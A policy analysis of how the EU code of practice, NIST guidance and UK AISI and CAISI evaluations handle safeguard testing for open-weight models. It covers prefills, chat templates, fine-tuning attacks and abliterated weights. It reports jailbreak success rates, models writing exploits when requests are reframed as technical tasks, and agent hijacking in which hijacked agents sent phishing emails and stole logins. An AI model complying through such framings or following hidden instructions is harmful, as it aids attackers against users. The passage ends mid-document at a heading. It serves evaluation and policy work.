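The main limit on Appendix 3.3 is the clause about depth, which scales testing to how much the developer relies on its safeguards. A developer whose decision to release doesn't depend on refusals therefore has little to test under this appendix, perhaps almost nothing. Measure 5.1 has no such clause. It commits signatories to safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with the same two examples, and "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This requirement applies to the safeguards rather than the tests, but signatories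 must also describe in their report how each safeguard meets it, which they could hardly do without testing. The phrase about release strategy is the closest the chapter comes to an instruction specific to open weights. It matters because refusals that are robust enough behind an API may not be robust enough once the weights are public.

One drafting principle in the European Commission's third draft was that commitments might need adapting for providers who release weights freely, because they have different tools available. The final text of the chapter has no separate measures for these providers. The third draft's headline commitment on risk analysis had signatories "considering their effectiveness and robustness" whenever they implemented mitigations. The final text has them ensure that evaluations assess how effective mitigations are under pressure, to a depth that depends on how much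 signatories rely on those mitigations. The final wording is firmer, though partly because a headline commitment is naturally looser than an appendix.

### What the testers receive

Appendix 3.4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives evaluation teams more access than a downloader would get. They receive adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate," its activations (the numbers it computes internally), gradients, logits and chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and attackers use them to search automatically for text that defeats refusals. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. With logits, a tester can often see in one run that the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a compliant reply, which would take a few hundred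 replies to find by sampling alone.

The words "as appropriate" weaken the list but don't make it optional, since the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to the purpose. The example of a version with the fewest mitigations is a "helpful-only" model, which a developer has trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse. Appendix 3.4 adds "if it exists", so it doesn't by itself oblige a developer to build one. NIST's suggestion to consider testing without safeguards also doesn't specify which version to test, but the EU text at least directs testers to the least protected one available.

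The glossary entry for "model" supports the same conclusion more broadly. Samwald and colleagues note there that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. In risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, "including" the most advanced, their counterparts with limited or no safety mitigations, and those in wide use. Since "including" sets a minimum, an evaluation of "the model" must cover a version with few or no safeguards. Developers who offer a model through an API usually keep such a version on their own servers, but anyone can make and share one from open weights, and a version with its refusals removed could come into wide use. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to count versions made by third parties, although the glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by other actors.

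Under Appendix 3.4, signatories also provide enough engineering support for teams to find and fix software bugs "or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". NIST's draft addresses this problem with refusals only implicitly. The same appendix calls for time to evaluate the model, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them the same kind of access, unless they can't find any despite an early search or the model qualifies for an exemption.

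### What this implies for prefills and templates

The consequences depend on why the developer thinks the model is safe. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of Model A, which learned dangerous chemistry but refuses to discuss it unless someone prefills its reply. The developer thinks the model is safe because of these refusals.

1. Signatories define tiers of risk by capability (Measure 4.1). Model A's knowledge puts it in a tier that is unacceptable without safeguards, so the decision to release depends entirely on its refusals.
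2. Appendix 3.3 scales the testing of safeguards to that dependence, so the testing has to be as broad and deep as it ever gets.
3. The testing has to include adversarial pressure, because the glossary makes "including" a minimum.
4. The pressure has to match the attackers in the developer's scenarios (Appendix 3.2). Anyone who has the weights can prefill a reply or drop the template.
5. The techniques have to be state of the art, so the developer can't skip a known attack on similar models without a good reason.
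6. The refusals have to be robust enough for the way the developer will release the model (Measure 5.1), and anyone with public weights can run a fine-tuning attack.

Model A fails at the fourth step. Under Measure 4.2, the developer can't proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, for example by retraining the model or withholding the weights. Model B, which learned the same chemistry but keeps refusing under every prompt and prefill, reaches the sixth step. If inexpensive fine-tuning removes its refusals, the developer has to argue either that they are still robust enough or that the model is safe for another reason.

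The fourth step is the one a developer would most likely contest. Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, so the developer could argue that it governs tests of capability and not tests of safeguards. This objection looks weak because the appendix applies to "the model evaluations" without distinction, and Appendix 3.3 makes the assessment of safeguards part of those evaluations. A recital also calls for interpreting every measure in light of its purpose. No authority has ruled on the objection.

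Suppose a developer wants to publish Model C, which never learned the chemistry, and claims that the model's capability is low. Appendix 3.3 requires little because the developer's decision doesn't depend on refusals. The main requirements come from Appendix 3.2, under which the developer has to show that it got the most out of the model. It has to remove refusals or work around them so that they don't lower the score. It can use a prefill or a prompt without the template, but neither is required, and a helpful-only version or a fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses is more thorough. The template still matters because testers need the one that gives the best performance.

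The developer of Model C probably also has to consider whether an attacker could teach the model what it lacks. The glossary defines elicitation as enhancing capabilities, and training the model on chemistry texts enhances them. If the scenarios include an attacker able to do that, the testers have to match that ability. OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. A developer could reply that adding new knowledge goes beyond eliciting what is already there. The definition doesn't clearly exclude that reading, since it covers the capabilities "of" the model that testers can likely attain.

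For a developer in the same position as Model C's developer, the code thus calls for a more demanding test than a prefill, which makes the prefill unnecessary. For a developer in the same position as Model A's developer, the code comes about as close to requiring prefills and templates as it does to requiring any technique it doesn't name.

### What goes into the Model Report

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the report includes the system prompt as part of a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. For an open-weight model, this prompt is only the default, and the measure doesn't require signatories to report what happens when a user replaces it.

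Measure 7.3 is more useful. Signatories report all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how they elicited the model, and how scores compare across model versions and across "the evaluation settings". They also compare the risk with safety and security mitigations in place against the risk "with the model fully elicited". These two test conditions are the closest the chapter comes to a required set, and a report with only a default-configuration result could not include the comparison. The measure doesn't list conditions in between, so a report needn't show how little effort it takes to get from the first to the second.

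The report also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Measure 7.3 doesn't specify whether the samples must include the exact string that the model received or only the user's question and the visible answer. The samples will show the template and any prefill only if they include the exact string.

Some of the best guidance on reporting test conditions is in the Code's glossary. Samwald and colleagues define a valid evaluation as one whose results are accurate in the test setting (internal validity) and a fair proxy for behaviour outside it (external validity). Developers may show internal validity by disclosing the parameters of the test environment and by re-running evaluations while varying conditions such as "the strength of prompts and safety and security mitigations". They may show external validity by documenting how the test environment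 differs from the real world. A developer following this guidance closely would record that its testers used the default template and that people who download the model do not have to. But the glossary lists these measures only as examples of what developers "may" do, so none of them is required.

The table uses the same rows as the one for NIST's draft.

| What the downloader controls | Nearest wording in the EU code | Standing |
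|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reported (Measure 7.1); given to evaluators (Appendix 3.4) | Explicit for reporting, not for varying |
| Chat template, raw completion | "Model configurations" (Appendix 1.3.3) | By inference |
| Prefill | "Jailbreaking" (Appendix 3.3, Measure 5.1) | By inference, as a form of the example |
| Sampling settings | Parameters of the test environment (glossary) | By inference, for reporting |
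| Number of attempts | Test-time compute and rate limits (Appendix 3.2) | Explicit, as examples |
| Tools and scaffolding | Match the expected use context (Appendix 3.2) | Explicit and required |
| Filters | Versions with the fewest mitigations (Appendix 3.4) | Explicit, "as appropriate" |
| Weights | Fine-tuning (Appendix 3.2); fine-tuning attacks (Appendix 3.3) | Explicit, as examples |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The drafters wrote in the third draft that measures should be specific, so that providers would clearly understand how to meet them. They also wanted the code to remain useful as technology changed rapidly, and proposed referring to sources that providers could monitor for developments. They left out the key performance indicators they had once planned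 and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A named list of test configurations would have made the code clearer but less able to keep up with technical change.

The AI Office could still supply such a list, and guidance that named prefills as part of adversarial pressure wouldn't require amending the code. Signatories recognise in a recital that the chapter is to be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The chairs asked the Office to issue guidance continually and the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

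### Similarly safe or safer models

Signatories can do less for a model that resembles one already accepted as safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of Claude at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar mitigations to a smaller one.

Under Appendix 2, the developer needs a "safe reference model" and must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and there must be no known differences that could materially increase the risk. A small gain in capability doesn't matter if it adds no material risk.

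A developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, offer outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer must still evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods under Measure 3.2, and the benchmarks used to qualify have to follow that measure too. So a developer can't earn the exemption by reporting low scores from a model that refuses to answer. For an open-weight model, the exemption removes the requirement for outside evaluation before release, when a bad result could still prevent publication.

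Two details could let an open-weight model qualify too easily. First, a reference model need not have gone through the code's assessment if it was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. It is enough that the developer has sufficient knowledge of the model, which the code assumes for the developer's own models, and that there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new open-weight model with its own model from 2024, which may never have been tested against prefill or fine-tuning attacks. Second, the glossary defines "model" as a single version when models are compared. This permits a comparison between two default versions, even though the versions stripped of safeguards matter more when weights are public.

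A closed reference model raises a different problem. Suppose a developer has accepted the risk of a model behind its API, partly because of the filters there, and then publishes the weights of a slightly weaker one. The new model has lower benchmark scores, but the developer can no longer filter its use or suspend accounts. In the July 2025 PDF, the third test covers known differences in "affordances" as well as in capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategy under affordances and other sources of risk. The Future of Life Institute's web copy omits "affordances" from that test and specifies that the benchmarks must measure both general and risk-specific capabilities. The outcome should be the same under both wordings, since the loss of filters is a difference in safety mitigations. But if the only change is that users gain control of the template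 and the reply, the developer's claim is harder to sustain under the PDF's wording.

The benchmark test also depends on having suitable benchmarks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes safety benchmarks as still in development.

Judging by its terms, the third draft was narrower. Its commitment on risk analysis referred to "safe originator models", which implies that one model descends from another, as when a developer shrinks or fine-tunes a model to make a new one. The final text requires only similarity, so a model trained from scratch can qualify. The wording changed in the same way in a template safety framework from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The version based on the third draft has a section on "safely derived models", and in the version that METR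 (2025) adapted to the final chapter, the section is called "Similarly safe or safer models".

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. If the developer's model has open weights, people will keep using their copies during that time.

### Who has signed, and what enforcement there has been

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere, which have all released weights for some of their models. xAI, which has released weights for older Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, are not on the list. The Commission notes that new signatures may take time to appear.

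A company that has signed may not have an open-weight model in scope, because the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that haven't signed are still subject to Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, have to demonstrate compliance through other means. The Code's wording discussed above, including the commitment to match the elicitation abilities of misuse actors, doesn't bind them. To find their tests inadequate, the AI Office would have to show that the tests fell short of the Act's own wording, which refers to adversarial testing and the state of the art.

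The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a little over two months. According to its page on the code, a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to keep the code's application consistent. The page mentions no requests for information, model evaluations or penalties. This is weak evidence that there have been none, since the Commission could announce such steps elsewhere or not at all, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what signatories send to the AI Office. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected enforcement to be gradual, with the Office focusing on some areas before others, and hoped for a significant effect by mid-2026.

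Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether signatories test beyond the defaults. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, while the public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report has to justify the decision to release, but it needn't contain the Measure 7.3 material on how the testers elicited the model. For an open-weight model, the Office could therefore receive that information three weeks after the weights became available for anyone to download.

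## Other official guidance, state laws and government tests of open models

British government researchers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have been blunter about open weights than NIST or the drafters of the EU code, although their advice is not binding. UK AISI's web post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates methods for limiting or measuring the risk of an open-weight release. The institute describes the ratings as its safeguards researchers' best guesses.

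The methods UK AISI considers most important include curating the training data to reduce the risk and running a "full-access audit", in which auditors get the weights, to measure it. The institute argues that sending a model text and reading its replies is useful but can't show what happens after someone modifies the model. It therefore calls worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Neither the NIST draft nor the EU code ties a fine-tuning test to the release of weights this directly.

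UK AISI describes testing only one departure from the developer defaults, altered weights. It doesn't mention system prompts, chat templates, prefills or sampling settings. It expects filters that developers ship with a model to help against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, but it doesn't describe a test of how much they help.

The institute argues for fine-tuning tests because some safeguards resist tampering much better than others. Some developers train a model to resist later tampering, but UK AISI reports that an attacker can undo current versions of this training in minutes with a few dozen examples. In a study UK AISI co-wrote with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering harmful material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. UK AISI's high opinion of data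 filtering therefore isn't independent evidence, but the difference still matters for testing because only an attack would show which protection lasts.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that together form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards in general. It is a research proposal with no legal force. The accompanying introduction, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Retraining a model's weights goes beyond eliciting information or actions from it.

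### State laws and Chinese controls

Unlike this advice, state laws can bind developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers write their own frameworks, so they mostly choose the test conditions too.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. China's economic planning agency has also said that it is speeding up new safety standards for developers. Neither is a testing guideline, but enforcing the export ban would require some way to measure what a model can do.

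Ding and Anderson also report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A test under the defaults couldn't show whether such a model had merely learned to refuse, like the hypothetical Model A, or lacked the skills, like Model C.

The table puts the three questions to the UK AISI post and, for comparison, to the NIST draft and the EU code.

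| Text | Legal force | Covers open weights? | Adversarial testing? | Configurations beyond the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on open-weight risk | None | Yes, its whole subject | Calls fine-tuning tests crucial | Altered weights |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | None, voluntary | Yes | Recommends red-teaming | Fine-tuned weights, tools, no safeguards |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Commitment by signatories, under a binding Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Commits signatories to it | Fine-tuned weights, tools, fewest mitigations |

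### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2

Governments have also tested open models themselves. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs NIST's CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and most of the leading Chinese models it has tested have open weights. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's methods show what an official evaluation currently includes.

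CAISI's first large study, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through a vendor's API.

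The 94 percent figure is informative even without a test of modified weights, because an attacker who can fine-tune R1-0528 can also use the jailbreak. The 8 percent figure is harder to interpret because three of the four American models in the study were closed, and NIST's announcement gives no separate jailbreak figure for the one open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

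The ordinary configuration is a much better test condition for hijacking than for misuse. The person running the model is the victim and has no reason to remove its safeguards, while the attacker usually controls only an email or a document. A tester would therefore learn little about hijacking from using a prefill. The system prompt and tools still matter because companies that build agents write their own, but the tester can concentrate on setups a company would plausibly deploy.

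In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It measured capabilities and censorship but published no results on whether the model would refuse harmful requests. The censorship results varied with the language used. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. Refusal rates could also vary by language.

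CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro describes its setup in more detail. CAISI ran the model on cloud machines with the settings DeepSeek recommends for temperature, top-p, context length, reasoning and the system prompt. It checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark. It concluded that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks and says it committed to its own set in advance.

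The evaluation covered capabilities only. Using the developer's settings is a sensible way to measure capabilities, since the developer usually wants its model to score well. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to likely differences in system prompts, scaffolding and token budgets.

### GLM-5.2, the fullest account of a setup

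Of these evaluations, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its test setup in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's API and other hosts, and warned that tests run there might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

CAISI also had to choose a numerical precision. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 with 16 bits for each weight, but CAISI used a version rounded to 8 bits because that seemed to be what Z.ai serves to customers. Rounding makes a model cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse, so CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the loss was small. Neither the NIST draft nor the EU code mentions precision, although everyone who downloads a model has to choose one.

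The other settings, including the system prompt, followed Z.ai's recommendations. For the mathematics tests, CAISI also used a Z.ai prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The prompt contains no mathematics, so the difference comes only from a formatting instruction.

CAISI handled safeguards differently in the two halves of the assessment. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American closed models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, turned off. All the models, including GLM-5.2, kept the refusals their developers had trained into them. CAISI did not test any "abliterated" version, meaning one whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals. This setup allows a fair comparison between models, but trained refusals could still lower capability scores.

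Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's score much on cyberattack tasks. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI checked ten of the tasks for refusals and found none from GLM-5.2 in up to 300 turns. Its score most likely reflects what it could do with the tools and budget it was given.

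CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated harmful purpose. It made the requests plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. A tester who used only these requests might have concluded that the model's cyber safeguards were fairly strong, but the model would work on an exploit without objecting when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task.

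GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The benchmark measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone. CAISI also left the refusals in place, so it's unknown how GLM-5.2 would have answered the questions it declined.

CAISI calls the safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. A test on an abliterated copy would have shown how far the real risk exceeds that bound. CAISI doesn't explain why it didn't run one.

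### The UK's cyber comparison

UK AISI's 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

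UK AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. Overall, it estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

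DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly those that involved reverse engineering software, but the testers got past these refusals with a few retries. A tester who sampled only one reply per task would have recorded some of those refusals as failures and underestimated the model's capabilities.

UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't use special elicitation to improve their performance. This falls short of the worst-case fine-tuning that the institute recommends before a release. But both models were already public, so the test couldn't have informed the decision to release them. The test was meant to estimate how long defenders have before capabilities like those of today's closed models spread without the same safeguards, and a slight underestimate would make that time look longer than it is.

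The models had equal token budgets, but their costs differed widely. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs. UK AISI cautions that real computing costs may differ, since it didn't use the developers' own services for the open models. Even so, comparing models at equal token budgets probably understates how useful a cheap model is to an attacker who can keep trying. This advantage would shrink against a real company, where repeated failures might set off alarms, unlike in the simulation.

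### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. This is the kind of staged release that NIST's draft suggests, and it let outsiders publish results while Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights.

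Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The most capable models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which shows that it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself.

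The safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't describe that setup or say whether they had the weights or only a connection to a server run by someone else. NIST's draft suggests recording a red team's level of access. With that record, readers would know whether the testers could have modified the model.

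The next table shows who ran each model, how the testers dealt with refusals and which settings they don't report.

| Models | Published by | Who ran them | Refusals | Settings not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, in its announcement | CAISI, according to Ticong | Tried a common jailbreak | System prompt, template, sampling |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Not stated | No safeguard results | System prompt, template, sampling (refers to the DeepSeek report for methods) |
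| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | CAISI | No safeguard results | Template, precision |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | CAISI | Left in the weights; tried 30 public jailbreaks | Template, prefill, replies per request |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Not stated, but not the developers' own services | Repeated the refused tasks | System prompt, template, sampling |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Not stated | Did not prevent the cyber tests | Level of access, system prompt, template, sampling |

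Test results are hard to compare when reports omit the settings. NIST (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and reported a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench. Six days later, the Kimi K3 assessment reported 24 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The difference is almost three times the 0.9-point margin that CAISI had given. CAISI got the first score using its own reimplementation of the benchmark, with a limit of 300 messages per task and a feature called AutoNudge switched on. The later assessment doesn't state the message limit or the scaffolding, so a reader can't tell whether the testers changed the settings, the scoring or the host.

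## The case for leaving the choice of test conditions to the developer

Some argue that official guidance should describe the attacker whom testers have to match and let testers choose the settings. They say a fixed list of settings would make tests worse at finding danger and would burden developers whose models add little risk. They think avoiding these problems is worth some loss of comparability. Discrepancies like the one between GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores, published six days apart, lead others to want guidance that specifies the settings.

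### Naming the attacker instead of the settings

Guidance can require testers to do at least as well as the people likely to attack a model, using the best methods known at the time. Testers then have to try prefills if attackers use them, and the requirement also covers new attacks as researchers publish them, with no need to amend the text. Both main texts take roughly this approach. NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor, and signatories of the EU code commit to matching the misuse actors in their own scenarios.

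Official lists are slow to change. NIST took six months to produce a second draft of its guidance, and almost 21 months later there is no sign of a final one. If its first draft, in July 2024, had included a list of test configurations, the list would probably have had no entry for prefilling a model's reasoning separately from its answer, because few models then wrote out a separate block of reasoning. NIST comes close to giving this kind of change as a reason for its flexibility in general, since it describes best practices for evaluating capabilities as still "in flux" and expects new ones to appear. It doesn't explain why the draft has no list of configurations. The EU code's drafters said they wanted it to stay useful as technology changed.

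Among the public comments on NIST's drafts, SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) comes closest to this argument. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, warned against a one-size-fits-all approach to open models, partly because bad actors' abilities keep advancing. Its comment was about reducing risk, but the same reasoning applies to tests.

The objection that required test conditions will go out of date applies more to a list of particular attacks than to a list of things a downloader can change. A jailbreak that works this year may fail on next year's models. But as long as language models work by continuing text, anyone who has the weights can write the start of the model's reply.

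A published list also lets developers train to the test. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a version of this problem in their comments on the first draft. A model might do well on a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction only because it had memorised the questions, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Training to a safeguard test would make a model look safer than it is. If a standard printed ten exact prefills, a developer could train its model to refuse after those ten, and the model would pass even if an attacker could get past its safeguards with a different prefill. The list would have done some good if the training taught the model to resist prefills in general, but a tester could find that out only by trying prefills that weren't on it. The objection is therefore strongest against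 exact wordings. A standard that required testing with prefills but didn't specify them would be much harder to game.

A list might also direct effort to the wrong place. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a harmful purpose, but would work on an exploit presented as an ordinary technical task. A tester could have spent weeks running openly malicious requests through every template and prefill on a list without learning this. One who started by asking how a criminal would use the model might have tried the technical framing on the first day. A developer can still run other tests, but with a limited budget and a deadline will do the required ones first.

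### The argument from marginal risk

Open-model developers and trade groups had a different complaint about the first draft, arguing that a developer's duties should depend on marginal risk. The AI Alliance asked NIST to adopt this standard, noting that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is also part of the Commerce Department, had already done so in a report on open weights.

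Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank, called NTIA's report irreconcilable with NIST's first draft, published four days earlier. NTIA weighed the added risks of open weights against their added benefits, while NIST, he argued, pressed developers to keep models closed. He overstated his case when he wrote that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page. The July draft also told developers to weigh benefits when they set their risk thresholds, and to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from other models and tools. Jung had a stronger argument that some of the practices, such as preventing theft of the weights, made no sense for a model that anyone can download.

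Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is about as good at chemistry as one people can already download. Someone who removes the new model's refusals gets nothing they couldn't have got by removing the old model's. Testing the new model in 30 configurations would reveal a lot about how its refusals fail but almost nothing about how much danger its release adds. This is a good reason not to require exhaustive safeguard testing for a model that clearly trails what is already public.

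A developer that says its model trails one already released still has to show this with a capability test that uses equally thorough elicitation on both models. The baseline also shifts as new models are released. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, while the total increase may be large.

Marginal risk can also justify stricter treatment. Schuett and colleagues agreed that NIST should treat open developers differently, but wanted more extensive risk assessments before the release of a highly capable open model. They also recommended that developers not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. They pointed out that an open model's safeguards can be removed, that its release cannot be reversed, and that nobody can keep it from particular users, such as terrorists.

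NIST accepted the principle, and its January 2025 draft covers only marginal risk. The draft doesn't exempt models behind the frontier or adopt the rule Schuett and colleagues proposed for leading models.

### Cost and shared responsibility

The comments support a narrower cost argument than the most familiar one, that small developers can't pay for exhaustive testing. The AI Alliance wrote that inconsistent frameworks create compliance costs that small companies can't afford, which strengthens the largest firms. It gave no figures for the cost of testing itself. The same concern could also favor prescribed test conditions, since a single list that every jurisdiction accepted might cost a small company less than several vague duties that each need a lawyer's interpretation.

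Schuett and colleagues argued more convincingly for proportionality. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that met NIST's criteria on size and training method, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks. Running a full test programme on all of them would have put most of the effort into models that posed no serious risk. They proposed lighter versions of the practices for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and more extensive versions above that.

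In the January draft, NIST says that implementation may vary with the developer's size and resources. Size is a poor substitute for the threshold that Schuett and colleagues had in mind, because an attacker can do as much with a dangerous model published by a small company as with the same model from a large one. Hiring biologists for a red team or running a serious fine-tuning attack is expensive, while repeating an automated test with a different template mostly takes computing time. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against requiring expert testing of every model than against requiring a handful of automated variations. It is weakest in the EU, where the duty falls on companies that have already paid for a very large training run.

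Commenters also argued that responsibility belongs partly to the people who modify and deploy a model. The AI Alliance said that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task with very different risks, and that the original developer can't foresee every use. It feared that the July draft would have developers micromanaging other people's products. SIIA agreed, and said that measuring misuse depends heavily on who uses the model and how. Outside industry, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that its earlier comments had stressed the same point.

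NIST responded by adding a section on the roles of eight groups, from cloud companies to the public. It suggests that people who adapt a model start from the original developer's information and pay particular attention to the objectives on mitigating and monitoring misuse. It tells them to review all the objectives if necessary, but doesn't single out the one on measurement. This still leaves most of the testing to the original developer.

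Sharing responsibility makes sense for ordinary products. A bank that builds a customer service agent writes the system prompt and connects the tools, so it can test that configuration better than the model's developer can. The argument mostly fails for deliberate misuse, because the person who changes the configuration may be the attacker. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to recommend that open developers red-team for misuse before release, and said only that they can't control what others do afterwards.

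### Commenters who wanted more specific advice

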